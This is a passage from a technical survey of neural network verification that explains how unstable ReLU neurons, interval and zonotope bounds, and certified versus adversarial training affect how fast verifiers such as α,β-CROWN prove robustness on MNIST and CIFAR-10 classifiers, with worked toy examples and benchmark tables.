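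The method looks at only one nearby image at a time, so it can miss neurons that switch elsewhere in the region. It therefore tends to underestimate instability, whereas interval bounds overestimate it. Even so, networks trained this way had many more provably stable neurons in the experiments. The researchers trained MNIST networks at radius 0.3 and checked 1,000 test images with α,β-CROWN, allowing 120 seconds for each. The four versions of the largest network, which had about 1.9 million parameters, had almost the same accuracy under attack at radius 0.2, between 95.5% and 96.1%. After consistency training, 68.7% of the neurons were stable and the verifier proved 46.3% of the images robust. With the two kinds of adversarial training and the ReLU stability loss, at most 17.2% of the neurons were stable and the verifier proved at most 2.3% of the images robust.

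Adding the consistency term to adversarial training made an even larger difference. With PGD-based adversarial training alone, the verifier could prove only 0.2% of the images robust at radius 0.2. With the term, it proved 83.4%, and the mean time fell from 113 to 25 seconds. Accuracy under attack rose only from 95.5% to 95.9%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Most of the images were probably already robust without the term, but the verifier could not prove it in time.

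The comparison with the ReLU stability loss is less trustworthy. One of the smaller networks appears to have the same architecture that Xiao and colleagues used. In their experiments at radius 0.3, about 98% of its neurons were stable and the verifier proved 80.68% of the images robust. In the later comparison, only 1.4% of neurons were stable in the version trained with the stability loss, and the verifier proved 3.9% of the images robust. A different verifier is unlikely to explain this gap, so the later version was probably poorly tuned or lacked the L1 penalty and pruning. The paper's headline speed-up of up to 450% matches the comparison with this weak version, which took 39.1 seconds per image at radius 0.2, against 8.7 for consistency training. The speed-up over the faster of the two adversarial methods was 2.4-fold.

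A high share of stable neurons did not guarantee successful verification either. At radius 0.3, 52.5% of the largest network's neurons were stable after consistency training, compared with almost none under the other methods. Accuracy under attack was 91.9%, but the verifier proved no images robust within the limit. In a network that large, the unstable neurons evidently still left too many cases to check.

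### Rewriting a network without changing its function

All these training methods change the function that the network computes, so a proof could be faster partly because the network's predictions or robustness differ. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this problem with ReluSplitter, a program that takes a trained network and a property and, without further training, produces a second network that gives the same output for every input but has more unstable neurons.

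The stable neuron of the toy network, with pre-activation z = x₁ + 0.5 and range [0.9, 1.1], shows how this works.

1. The program computes this range and picks an offset strictly inside it, for example 1.
2. It replaces the neuron with two new ones, p = max(z − 1, 0) and q = max(1 − z, 0). Both pre-activations range over [−0.1, 0.1], so both neurons are unstable.
3. In an added layer, it places a neuron that computes max(p − q + 1, 0).

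If z = 1.06, then p = 0.06, q = 0 and the final output is 1.06. If z = 0.93, then p = 0, q = 0.07 and the output is 0.93. In general, p − q equals z − 1, so the last neuron receives the original pre-activation and produces the original output. Neurons that the program does not replace pass through the added layer unchanged. In a convolutional layer, the program must replace a whole filter at once, and it picks the offset that makes the most positions in the image unstable.

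In the original search, a single split completed the toy network's proof, giving lower bounds of 1 and 0.5 on the margin. After the rewriting, the triangle relaxation lets q be 0.05 at x₁ = 0.5, where the real neuron outputs 0. This lowers the second bound from 0.5 to 0, which is no longer positive, so the verifier has to split again.

The neurons p and q can never be active together, because their pre-activations always have opposite signs. A verifier that uses this fact needs only one extra split for each pair. Without it, each replaced neuron would add two binary choices and multiply the worst-case number of cases by four.

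### What the rewriting does to solve times

Li and Nguyen started with queries that a verifier could solve within 60 or 120 seconds. The queries came from four competition benchmarks: ACAS Xu (small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions), a set of fully connected MNIST networks, and two sets of image classifiers, Oval21 and SRI ResNet. The rewritten networks are also larger, which could slow a verifier by itself. As a control, Li and Nguyen made another version with the same added neurons and layer, but with settings that leave stable neurons stable. The verifier had three times the original time limit on both versions.

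The table shows how much solve time destabilisation added, after subtracting the control's slowdown, as a multiple of the original solve time. A value of 1 means that destabilisation added as much time as the original solve took.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, mean | α,β-CROWN, median | NeuralSAT, mean | NeuralSAT, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 11.54 | 0.02 | 5.28 | 0.25 |
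| Oval21 | 1.86 | 0.79 | 8.72 | 1.49 |
| SRI ResNet | 3.17 | 0.00 | 3.87 | 0.68 |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of queries became much slower while many barely changed. In the most extreme case, α,β-CROWN took more than 180 times as long as before. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to easy queries, where most of the solve time is fixed overhead such as loading software and reading files. When a relaxation settles the property at once, some extra relaxation error may not matter.

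The large slowdowns are probably underestimates, because the time limit capped the measured runtimes. On Oval21 and SRI ResNet, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 rewritten queries. When the researchers reran these with a 20-minute limit, the verifiers solved only seven, although they had solved every original version in under two minutes.

How much unstable neurons hinder verification also depends on the verifier. All four tools in the study solved the 41 original MNIST queries. After the rewriting, NeuralSAT still solved all of them, while nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN hardly slowed down. These networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can also make progress by dividing the input region into smaller boxes, which makes it less dependent on splitting neurons. That may explain the result, though the study did not test it.

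This is the clearest evidence that instability itself slows exact verification. The original and rewritten networks have the same accuracy, counterexamples and true robustness, so none of these can explain a difference in solve time. Comparing against the control removes most, but not all, of the effect of size. On SRI ResNet, α,β-CROWN took about four times as long on the control as on the original on average, and it timed out on some control queries whose destabilised versions it solved quickly. One reason may be that the researchers rewrote every first-layer filter in these networks, so the control replaced each neuron that was already unstable with two scaled copies that are also unstable.

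The experiment does not show how much of the gap between adversarially and certifiably trained networks comes from instability. The added neurons come in artificial pairs near the start of the network, and a single stable neuron could replace each pair. Unstable neurons that arise in training may affect the margin more or less than these do. As in training, each new unstable neuron also adds both a possible split and some relaxation error, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

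*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark built with ReluSplitter, and Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark again for 2026. It contains original queries from earlier competitions alongside their destabilised versions, so a tool's total score does not measure the effect of instability alone.

### Tighter bounds for the same network

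A verifier can also reduce the number of unstable neurons without changing the network, by computing tighter bounds. If loose bounds were the main reason ordinary networks are hard to verify, tighter bounds should make these networks nearly as easy to verify as certifiably trained ones.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much verification improves with tighter bounds. They solved linear programs to bound every neuron and every margin, which gives the tightest result possible when a verifier relaxes each ReLU separately. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

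The table shows results for one MNIST architecture with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The middle columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust, including those the network misclassifies. The quick method is the one Kolter and Wong use in training. The exact verifier, again that of Tjeng and colleagues, had up to an hour per image. The last column gives the share of images for which it found a counterexample.

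| Training | Radius | Quick bounds | Tightest linear programs | Exact verifier | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% | 20.43% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 16.25% |
| Linear-program bound | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% |

For the naturally trained network, the tightest linear programs proved about 10% more of the images robust than the quick bounds did. Branching then proved another 17%, and 28% were still undecided after an hour per image, although the network has only 200 neurons that could be unstable. For the certifiably trained network, the quick bounds were within four percentage points of the exact answer, so better bounds could improve the result only slightly.

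The remaining error comes from the relaxation itself, so more computation within the same relaxation cannot reduce it. The verifier has to branch or use a different kind of relaxation, unless training has already made the error small.

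## How training on interval bounds makes the bounds tight

Interval bound propagation is the loosest relaxation described so far. Its bounds are usually too wide to prove anything about an ordinary deep network, but they can be almost exact on a network trained to minimise them. Training can tighten the bounds because they depend on the network's weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers this way and found that they could prove nearly as many test images robust with intervals alone as with an exact solver.

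### The propagation rule

Interval bound propagation describes each neuron's possible values by a centre μ and a radius r, so that the value lies between μ − r and μ + r. At the input, the centres are the pixel values of the image and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b then gives

- new centres: Wμ + b
- new radii: |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the method applies the ReLU to the lower and the upper limit separately. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still uses the same rule.

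In the toy network from the first section, the unstable neuron has weights 10 and −10 and bias 0.5, and its inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value has centre 0.5 and radius 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so its range is [−1.5, 2.5]. After the ReLU, the range is [0, 2.5], with centre and radius both 1.25. The stable neuron has centre 1 and radius 0.1. The margin 10·y₂ − y₁ − 8 has centre 10 − 1.25 − 8 = 0.75 and radius 10 × 0.1 + 1.25 = 2.25, so its lower bound is −1.5, the crudest of the bounds in that example.

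The signs of the weights affect the centres of the intervals but not their radii. Intervals do not record which neurons rise and fall together, so every weight adds to the uncertainty.

The method needs little computation because the bounds take about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the training data for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for interval training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. A faster version of Kolter and Wong's linear-program bound took two minutes per pass.

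### The loss and its schedule

Gowal and colleagues compute the worst-case scores in the training loss by giving the correct digit the lowest score its interval allows and every other digit the highest.

Merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that defines the margin tightens the bound on the margin. Suppose a neuron ranges over [0, 1] and enters the score for 7 with weight 3 and the score for 1 with weight 2. Bounding the scores separately gives [0, 3] and [0, 2], so the margin between them could be as low as −2. Subtracting the weights first gives a margin equal to the neuron's output, which is never negative.

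The full loss is

κ · (loss at the unperturbed image) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case scores).

The weight κ starts at 1, which is equivalent to natural training, and falls gradually to 0.5 or 0. Meanwhile the radius rises from zero to its target, which on MNIST takes 10,000 of the 60,000 training steps.

Without the gradual rise, no network trained at radius 0.4 on MNIST exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network gets by answering 1 for every image. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the difficulty to the initial weights. Under a common initialisation, a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by √n/4, which is about 45 for the largest layer they used. After several layers, the worst-case margins are very negative. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to shrink all the scores towards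 a constant, which probably explains the low accuracy. Shi and colleagues chose smaller initial weights that keep the average width steady from layer to layer. Together with other changes, this shortened training on CIFAR-10 from thousands of passes through the data to 160.

### What the gradient changes

A neuron's radius is the sum of its absolute weights, each multiplied by the radius of the corresponding input neuron. Increasing |Wᵢⱼ| by a small amount therefore increases the radius of neuron i by rⱼ times that amount, so the loss pulls the weight towards zero in proportion to rⱼ. In the first layer, every rⱼ equals the perturbation radius ε, so the pull works like the L1 penalty in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, with ε setting its strength. In later layers, the pull is stronger on weights whose input neurons have larger radii. A weight stays away from zero if it raises the centre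 of the margin enough to offset the radius it adds.

Interval training produces sparse weights. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their interval-trained MNIST network were far sparser than those of a naturally trained one. But sparsity is not unique to interval training. The filters of the other robustly trained networks were also sparse, and training on the linear-program bound produced the sparsest.

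The loss also acts on unstable neurons. In the last hidden layer, an unstable neuron's output ranges over [0, u]. If the neuron enters a margin with a positive weight, it adds nothing to the guaranteed margin, which uses its lowest output, zero. If it enters with a negative weight −a, it lowers the guaranteed margin by a·u. It can therefore lower a guaranteed margin but never raise it. Training can remove this reduction by switching the neuron off, or by narrowing its range until the lower limit is above zero.

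In the toy network, either change lets interval arithmetic prove the property without branching. Lowering the unstable neuron's bias from 0.5 to −2 moves its range to [−4, 0], so the neuron is always inactive and the lower bound on the margin rises from −1.5 to 1. Reducing its weights from ±10 to ±2 instead narrows the range to [0.1, 0.9], so the neuron is always active and the bound becomes 0.1. These changes reduce the loss only by raising the bound on the margin, because the loss, unlike the ReLU stability loss, has no separate term for stability.

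### Effects that cancel

In an example by Xiao and colleagues, two hidden neurons compute x + 2 and −x + 2 for an input x in [0, 1]. The output is their sum, which is always 4, but interval bounds give [3, 5]. The input reaches the output along two paths, with effects +1 and −1. These effects cancel in the network, but the radius rule adds their absolute values and gets 2. Since x has radius 0.5, the computed output interval has radius 1.

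If training halves the two input weights, the neurons compute 0.5x + 2 and −0.5x + 2. The output is still always 4, but the interval bounds are now [3.5, 4.5]. If both weights fall to zero, the interval shrinks to the single value 4. Interval training rewards both changes because they tighten the bounds. Natural training does not, because the output stays the same. Adversarial training does not reward them either, because an attack only evaluates the output at particular points, where it is always 4.

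Natural training therefore tends to leave in place the many cancellations a network starts with. The initial weights have random signs, so the paths from an input to an output through a layer of d neurons have effects of both signs. Their signed sum grows roughly as √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows as d, so almost all of the effects cancel in a wide layer.

An exact verifier can often account for such cancellation. In the example, both neurons are always active, so a linear program retains their dependence on x and finds the exact answer, 4. Cancellation is harder to handle when the neurons are unstable, as with the two copies of the toy neuron with weights +100 and −100. During interval training, the bounds would subtract 250 units from the margin because of these copies, and the optimiser would soon shrink their weights.

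Wide intervals also make more neurons unstable in the next layer. A linear program over the triangle relaxation gives bounds at least as tight as intervals do, so it can prove stable any neuron that intervals prove stable. Interval training therefore helps mixed-integer verifiers too, whereas training on the gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues helped them little.

### How closely the weights adapt

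Gowal and colleagues compared interval training with natural training, adversarial training and training on the linear-program bound. To avoid favouring a network trained on the bound used to verify it, they verified all four kinds with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer formulation, allowing 10 minutes per image. If the solver timed out, they tried a linear-program relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. A dash means they could not bring the verified error below 100%.

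| Images and radius | Training | Error, unperturbed | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Natural | 0.65% | 27.72% | – |
| | Adversarial | 0.59% | 1.34% | – |
| | Linear-program bound | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| | Interval | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Natural | 16.66% | 87.24% | – |
| | Adversarial | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
| | Linear-program bound | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
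| | Interval | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |

These error rates are out of date. The certifiably trained network in De Palma's comparison, for example, had a verified error of 35.6% at the same CIFAR-10 radius. The gaps between the last two columns matter more here. For all but 12 of the 10,000 images, either the attack found a counterexample on the interval-trained MNIST network or the solver proved there was none. On the adversarially trained network, the attack failed on more than 98% of the images, but the solver could not establish a useful limit on the error rate.

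Training may not explain that whole difference. For each method, the table shows the best result over several network sizes and training radii, so the networks in different rows may have different architectures. The networks were also large, with up to 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. Tjeng and colleagues resolved 97% of the images on their adversarially trained network, but it had only 4,804 ReLUs and was trained with an L1 penalty.

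Gowal and colleagues then measured how much the solver improved on interval arithmetic alone for the interval-trained networks. On MNIST at radius 0.1, intervals alone gave a verified error of 2.92%, so the solver proved only 69 more images robust. At radius 0.4, verified error was 15.01% with intervals alone and 14.88% with the solver. On CIFAR-10, the gap was half a percentage point at radius 8/255 but nearly six points at 2/255. The larger gap at the smaller radius fits the mechanism, because interval training constrains the weights less when ε is small.

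A further experiment suggests that training adapts the weights to whatever bound it uses. At radius 0.4 on MNIST, with a simpler loss function, merging the last layer with the margin cut the interval-verified error of a small network from 30.09% to 26.21%. For a large network, merging made almost no difference (18.32% against 18.03%). With enough spare capacity, training can apparently find weights that make even the cruder bound, without merging, tight.

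### Measuring tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, turned the idea of cancellation into a measurement. For a network made only of linear layers, one can compute both the intervals and the smallest box that contains every possible output. With two layers and input radius ε, the radii are

- smallest box: |W₂W₁|ε
- interval propagation: |W₂||W₁|ε

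The first line multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so effects of opposite sign can cancel, while the second takes absolute values first. Tightness is the first radius divided by the second. It equals 1 when intervals are exact and 0 in the example with output 4. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor, so a network cannot become tighter just by having smaller outputs.

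For two layers with random initial weights and d neurons between them, the ratio of the expected radii is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Each further pair of layers multiplies the upper limit on tightness by another such factor, so four layers of that width start with a tightness of at most about 0.003. In a two-layer ReLU network, the initial ratio is about √2 times as large, because roughly half the neurons are inactive and drop out of both sums.

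For trained ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues keep each ReLU active or inactive, as it is at the unperturbed image, which makes the network linear near that image. They then compare how fast the two boxes grow as the radius increases from zero. On a small MNIST network, the ratio this gives was within about 0.5% of the exact ratio for radii up to the training radius. The table shows their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

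| Training | Radius | Accuracy, unperturbed | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| Interval | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| Interval | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval bounds are about 1,000 times as wide as necessary on the adversarially trained network, compared with 1.25 times on the interval-trained one. The comparison doesn't include a naturally trained network, but nothing in the mechanism suggests that its bounds would be tighter.

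In another experiment, Mao and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05. Interval training raised tightness steadily, up to 0.98, while adversarial training barely changed it. They also prove that in linear networks, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss from the perturbation never makes the bounds looser, under restrictive assumptions about how the two boxes respond to the weights.

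### Why accuracy falls

Tight intervals restrict what a network can compute. In a network with two linear layers, intervals are exact if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have effects of opposite sign. Networks with only non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some networks with negative weights.

The condition is strict even for a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If every hidden neuron has non-zero connections to all four, each neuron carries four paths, one from each input to each output. The product of the four paths' effects contains each of the neuron's weights twice, so it is positive, and an even number of the effects are negative. But the outputs require exactly one negative effect, that of x₂ on the second output. Some paths must therefore cancel, and intervals cannot be exact. With ten inputs and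 ten outputs, the same argument leaves only 19 of the 100 input-to-output effects with signs that can be chosen freely.

Setting some weights to zero can avoid this problem. If one hidden neuron depends only on x₁ and another only on x₂, no paths cancel and the intervals are exact for both outputs. This requires a separate neuron for each input, so tight networks benefit from width. Mao and colleagues make a similar point about compression. Suppose that images with very many pixels vary along only 100 directions. A layer of 100 neurons can then reproduce every image perfectly, but if the directions are random, the output intervals are about 64 times as wide as the input intervals. Even the smallest box containing every true output is about eight times as wide as the input box.

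Their experiments are consistent with this. For a fully connected MNIST network trained with interval bounds at radius 0.1, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. Tightness fell slightly, from 0.871 to 0.803. Adding depth helped less. On CIFAR-10, the share of training images certified using interval bounds peaked at seven layers and then declined, although a deeper network should be able to fit more.

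Robustness itself does not seem to require such a large loss of accuracy. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues misclassified 50.51% of unperturbed images and 60.1% under a 20-step attack. They cite a larger, adversarially trained network with error rates of 12.70% and 52.96%, respectively. However, nobody had proved that network's robustness, and an attack can miss counterexamples.

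An exact verifier also doesn't need the tightest possible intervals. In the experiment with varied radii, Mao and colleagues used a branch-and-bound verifier and found that full interval training reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and helped only from about 0.01. At small radii the verifier can evidently complete proofs with looser bounds, so the extra restriction on the network loses more correct answers than it gains in proofs. This is one reason later methods combine interval bounds with an adversarial loss.

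Earlier theory doesn't settle how much of this drawback is unavoidable. Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. However, such a network may be very large, and training may not find it. They also cite a 2022 result by Mirman and colleagues that intervals cannot precisely capture functions that are non-invertible at some points.

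### Neurons that are switched off

Some of the stability from interval training comes from neurons that are inactive and so go unused. The triangle relaxation is exact for every stable neuron, but interval bounds are exact only for inactive ones, because they pass on the width of an active neuron's interval without tracking how its output depends on its input. Shi and colleagues argue that interval training therefore tends to make neurons inactive rather than active, and they observed this imbalance in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. It was worse when the perturbation radius was increased quickly during training.

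The mixed-integer study gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, although its certifiably trained network used the linear-program bound in training, not interval bounds. Around a typical image, about two thirds of that network's neurons were switched off, compared with less than a fifth in the adversarially trained network, so the verifier was in effect working on a much smaller network. The two networks differed far less in unstable neurons.

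A neuron is dead only if it is inactive for every image. A neuron that is inactive around one image may still be useful for another, and averages per image cannot distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues warn that too many dead neurons reduce what a network can learn and block the gradients that could revive them.

They tried to restore the balance in two ways. The first was batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values in each layer so that they centre on zero, keeping more neurons active. Adding it to every layer of the CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 cut the error on unperturbed images from 57.08% to 53.80% and the interval-verified error from 69.43% to 67.01%. Batch normalisation has other effects on training, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better balance. The second was a penalty on the imbalance itself. Adding it to networks that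 already had batch normalisation and the new initial weights reduced the two errors by a further 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. With a shorter training schedule, the gain was within the variation between runs.

Interval bounds can therefore certify more images with fewer neurons switched off, so extreme inactivity is partly a side effect of the training method, and certification does not require it. However, Shi and colleagues verified their networks only with intervals and did not measure whether an exact verifier takes longer on the more balanced networks.

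## Standard, adversarial and certified training side by side

The 2019 mixed-integer study compared certified with adversarial training but included no naturally trained network of similar size. One benchmark in the annual verification competition, CORA, includes such networks. It shares its name with a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, whose developers proposed the benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe its nine networks, which share one architecture of seven layers with 250 ReLUs each. The developers trained this architecture on three image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using natural training, interval bound propagation and set-based training on each.

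### Training on zonotopes

Set-based training replaces the intervals of interval bound propagation with zonotopes, which can record how neurons vary together. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, define a zonotope by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_q, called generators. It contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q,

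where each β can take any value from −1 to 1.

Several neurons can depend on the same β, so effects that cancel in the network also cancel in the zonotope. In the earlier example, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons that compute x + 2 and −x + 2. If we write x as 0.5 + 0.5β, the neurons become 2.5 + 0.5β and 1.5 − 0.5β, and their sum is exactly 4, whereas intervals gave [3, 5].

An unstable ReLU still causes an error, because a zonotope cannot represent the bend at zero exactly. The usual approach encloses the ReLU in a slanted band of constant height, which adds one generator. For the unstable toy neuron, with range [−1.5, 2.5], the band runs from 0.625·z to 0.625·z + 0.9375. This gives a lower bound of −0.25 on the toy network's margin, the same as the triangle relaxation and much tighter than the −1.5 from intervals.

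Interval training computes one gradient, at the worst output the bounds allow. Set-based training computes a different gradient for every possible output and uses these gradients to pull the outputs towards the centre of the zonotope. Its loss has one term for the zonotope's position, which controls accuracy, and another for the zonotope's size. Koller and colleagues want networks that a verifier can prove robust without splitting any neurons.

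### Mostly counterexamples

The CORA benchmark has 180 queries, 20 for each network, with an average time limit of 30 seconds. The two best tools in 2026 were α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. Each proved 25 properties, found 127 counterexamples and left 28 queries undecided.

Exact search contributed very little to these results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the same competition, runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds with linear relaxations, but never branches. It solved 147 of the 152 queries that the best tools solved. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN and two other tools, scoring each by its points as a percentage of the best tool's.

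| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 28 | 100.0 |
| SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 33 | 96.7 |
| NNV | 0 | 104 | 76 | 68.4 |
| nnenum | 21 | 1 | 158 | 14.5 |

NNV proved no properties but scored nearly five times as much as nnenum, which proved 21. A high score on this benchmark mainly reflects a good attack, and many of the networks are evidently easy to attack.

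### One architecture, three outcomes

The published results list the queries by number and don't name the networks, but the first 60 results repeat in groups of three. The benchmark has 60 properties and 180 queries, so each group probably tests one image on three differently trained networks. The table calls these networks A, B and C, in the order they appear in each group. The times are for α,β-CROWN and exclude its start-up time.

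| Network | Counterexample | Proved | Undecided | Mean time, solved queries | Mean time, timeouts counted as 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.26 s | 3.2 s |
| B | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0.28 s | 28.5 s |
| C | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |

A is most likely the naturally trained network, since the verifier found a counterexample for 18 of 20 images in about a quarter of a second each. B and C would then come from interval and set-based training, but the results do not show which is which. B seems less likely to be the naturally trained network, because A would then have come from a method meant to produce robust networks.

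Assuming that A is the naturally trained network, B and C both resist attack. The verifier proved C robust around every image in one or two seconds, but it could prove nothing about B. If the assumption is right, training on computed bounds was not enough to make B easy to verify, much as the gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues did not make their network easy for a mixed-integer verifier. A longer time limit might settle some of B's queries, but the benchmark's limit is deliberately short to reward fast verification.

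The remaining 120 queries gave very different results, with 108 counterexamples, five proofs and seven timeouts. If the first 60 queries cover one image collection, probably MNIST, the rest cover the other two. Naturally trained networks account for 40 of the 120, so at least 68 of the 80 queries on the other networks have counterexamples. The other two training methods evidently did not produce much robustness on harder images at the radii tested. It is unclear from the benchmark's description whether the networks classify all the chosen images correctly, so some of the counterexamples may be unperturbed images.

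### Why average times mislead

The networks rank differently in the last two columns of the table. The average time over solved queries alone is four times as long for C as for A, although C is the only one of the three that the verifier could prove robust. B's average is almost as short as A's because its one solved query had an easy counterexample. If timeouts count as 30 seconds, C is the fastest and B by far the slowest.

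The average over all queries is the sum of three terms:

- share with a counterexample × average time to find one
- share proved × average time for a proof
- share undecided × time limit

Training affects how many queries end in a counterexample or a proof, as well as how long each query takes. A non-robust network can have a low average verification time because a single counterexample ends the search, and an attack often finds one before the verifier needs to branch. A proof has to cover the whole region, so it takes longer unless the relaxation is tight. Queries are slowest when the attack fails and the relaxation is too loose for a proof, because the verifier then has to branch.

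The radius determines how many queries fall into this slow group. At a very small radius, even a naturally trained network has few unstable neurons and is easy to prove robust around most images. At a large radius, counterexamples are easy to find around most images. In between, solve times can rise steeply and then fall as the radius grows.

Gowal and colleagues' results show that a radius commonly used for robust networks can fall at either of the last two stages. An attack fooled their naturally trained CIFAR-10 network on most images, so an exact verifier could have answered most queries quickly. On their naturally trained MNIST network, the attack usually failed but the solver could not prove robustness either, so most queries required a lot of computation.

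A fair comparison therefore needs to separate proofs, counterexamples and timeouts, or use networks with similar shares of each. The convolutional pair in the 2019 study nearly meets the second condition, because both networks had adversarial errors below 8% and nearly all the work went into proofs. Easy counterexamples therefore cannot explain the 39-fold gap. A similar ratio between a natural and a certifiably trained network would mean little without the outcomes, because the natural network may be quick to verify only because it is easy to fool.

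### Instability layer by layer

Another way to compare training methods is to examine the bounds inside the network, which exist whatever the answer to the query. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10. All their networks for this comparison had seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. For each image collection, they compared natural training, PGD-based adversarial training and four certified methods:

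- SABR computes bounds over small, selected parts of the perturbation region.
- TAPS combines interval bounds with a PGD attack.
- CURE trains for several kinds of perturbation at once.
- Certified patch defence trains against arbitrary changes to a small patch of the image.

The study concerns proof sharing, which speeds up thousands of related queries about one image. After proving one query, the verifier takes the query's bounds at some layer, widens them as far as it can while still completing the proof through the remaining layers, and stores the result as a template. If a later query's bounds at that layer fit inside the template, that query is proved too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

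A template must be at least as wide as the bounds of every query it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those queries is also unstable in the template. If different queries make different neurons unstable, the template has to include all of those unstable neurons and may become too loose to prove anything.

Das and colleagues measure this by the share of neurons in a layer that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a chosen fraction p of the queries. At p = 1, a neuron counts only if it is stable in every query.

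Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of 1,000 queries makes 20 of them unstable. A plain count gives 10% unstable neurons, whichever neurons they are. If the same 20 are unstable every time, 90% of the layer is jointly stable at p = 1. If the instability is spread evenly, each neuron is unstable in 100 of the queries, so no neuron is jointly stable at p = 1, but all 200 are at p = 0.9. Averaging the measure over all values of p gives the average share of stable neurons per query, from which the plain count can be recovered.

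The main experiment allowed arbitrary changes to between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels, with 1,000 queries for each of 100 images per network. The researchers computed bounds for each query with DeepZ, an incomplete verifier based on zonotopes. They found similar trends with small patches and, on MNIST, with slight changes in rotation, contrast and brightness.

In the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually fell quickly as p rose, whatever the training method. Each query changes different pixels, which feed directly into that layer. The share fell much less in later layers. On MNIST, though, SABR and TAPS networks kept high joint stability even in the first layer.

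The training method most clearly affected how often a later query fitted inside a template. Networks trained naturally or with PGD generally had fewer matches than certifiably trained ones. On MNIST, the gap was largest in the early layers and narrowed later, but on CIFAR-10 it persisted in all layers. The certified methods also differed from one another. In the second layer on MNIST, a single template covered about 80% of queries on the TAPS network but less than 60% on the network trained with certified patch defence.

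Unstable neurons explain only part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the early layers of the natural and PGD-trained networks had high joint stability, yet few queries fitted a template. A neuron can be stable in every query but have very different bounds from one query to the next. If its range is [0.1, 0.9] in one query and [5, 9] in another, it is always active in both, but a template that covers both must span [0.1, 9]. This extra width passes through the rest of the network. Certified training therefore seems to make bounds more alike across queries, as well as making neurons stable.

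The reverse also occurred in CURE's MNIST network, where joint stability was low at the strictest values of p but templates still covered about 60% to 80% of the queries from the second layer onwards. A template can be useful without covering every query, so instability in a minority of queries may not matter.

These results support the general pattern but do not measure how long exact verification takes. Similar bounds help a verifier reuse proofs, whereas a branch-and-bound search on a single query depends on how tight the bounds are. The regions also differ from those in the other comparisons, because a few pixels could change completely while the rest stayed fixed.

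### When cruder bounds prove more

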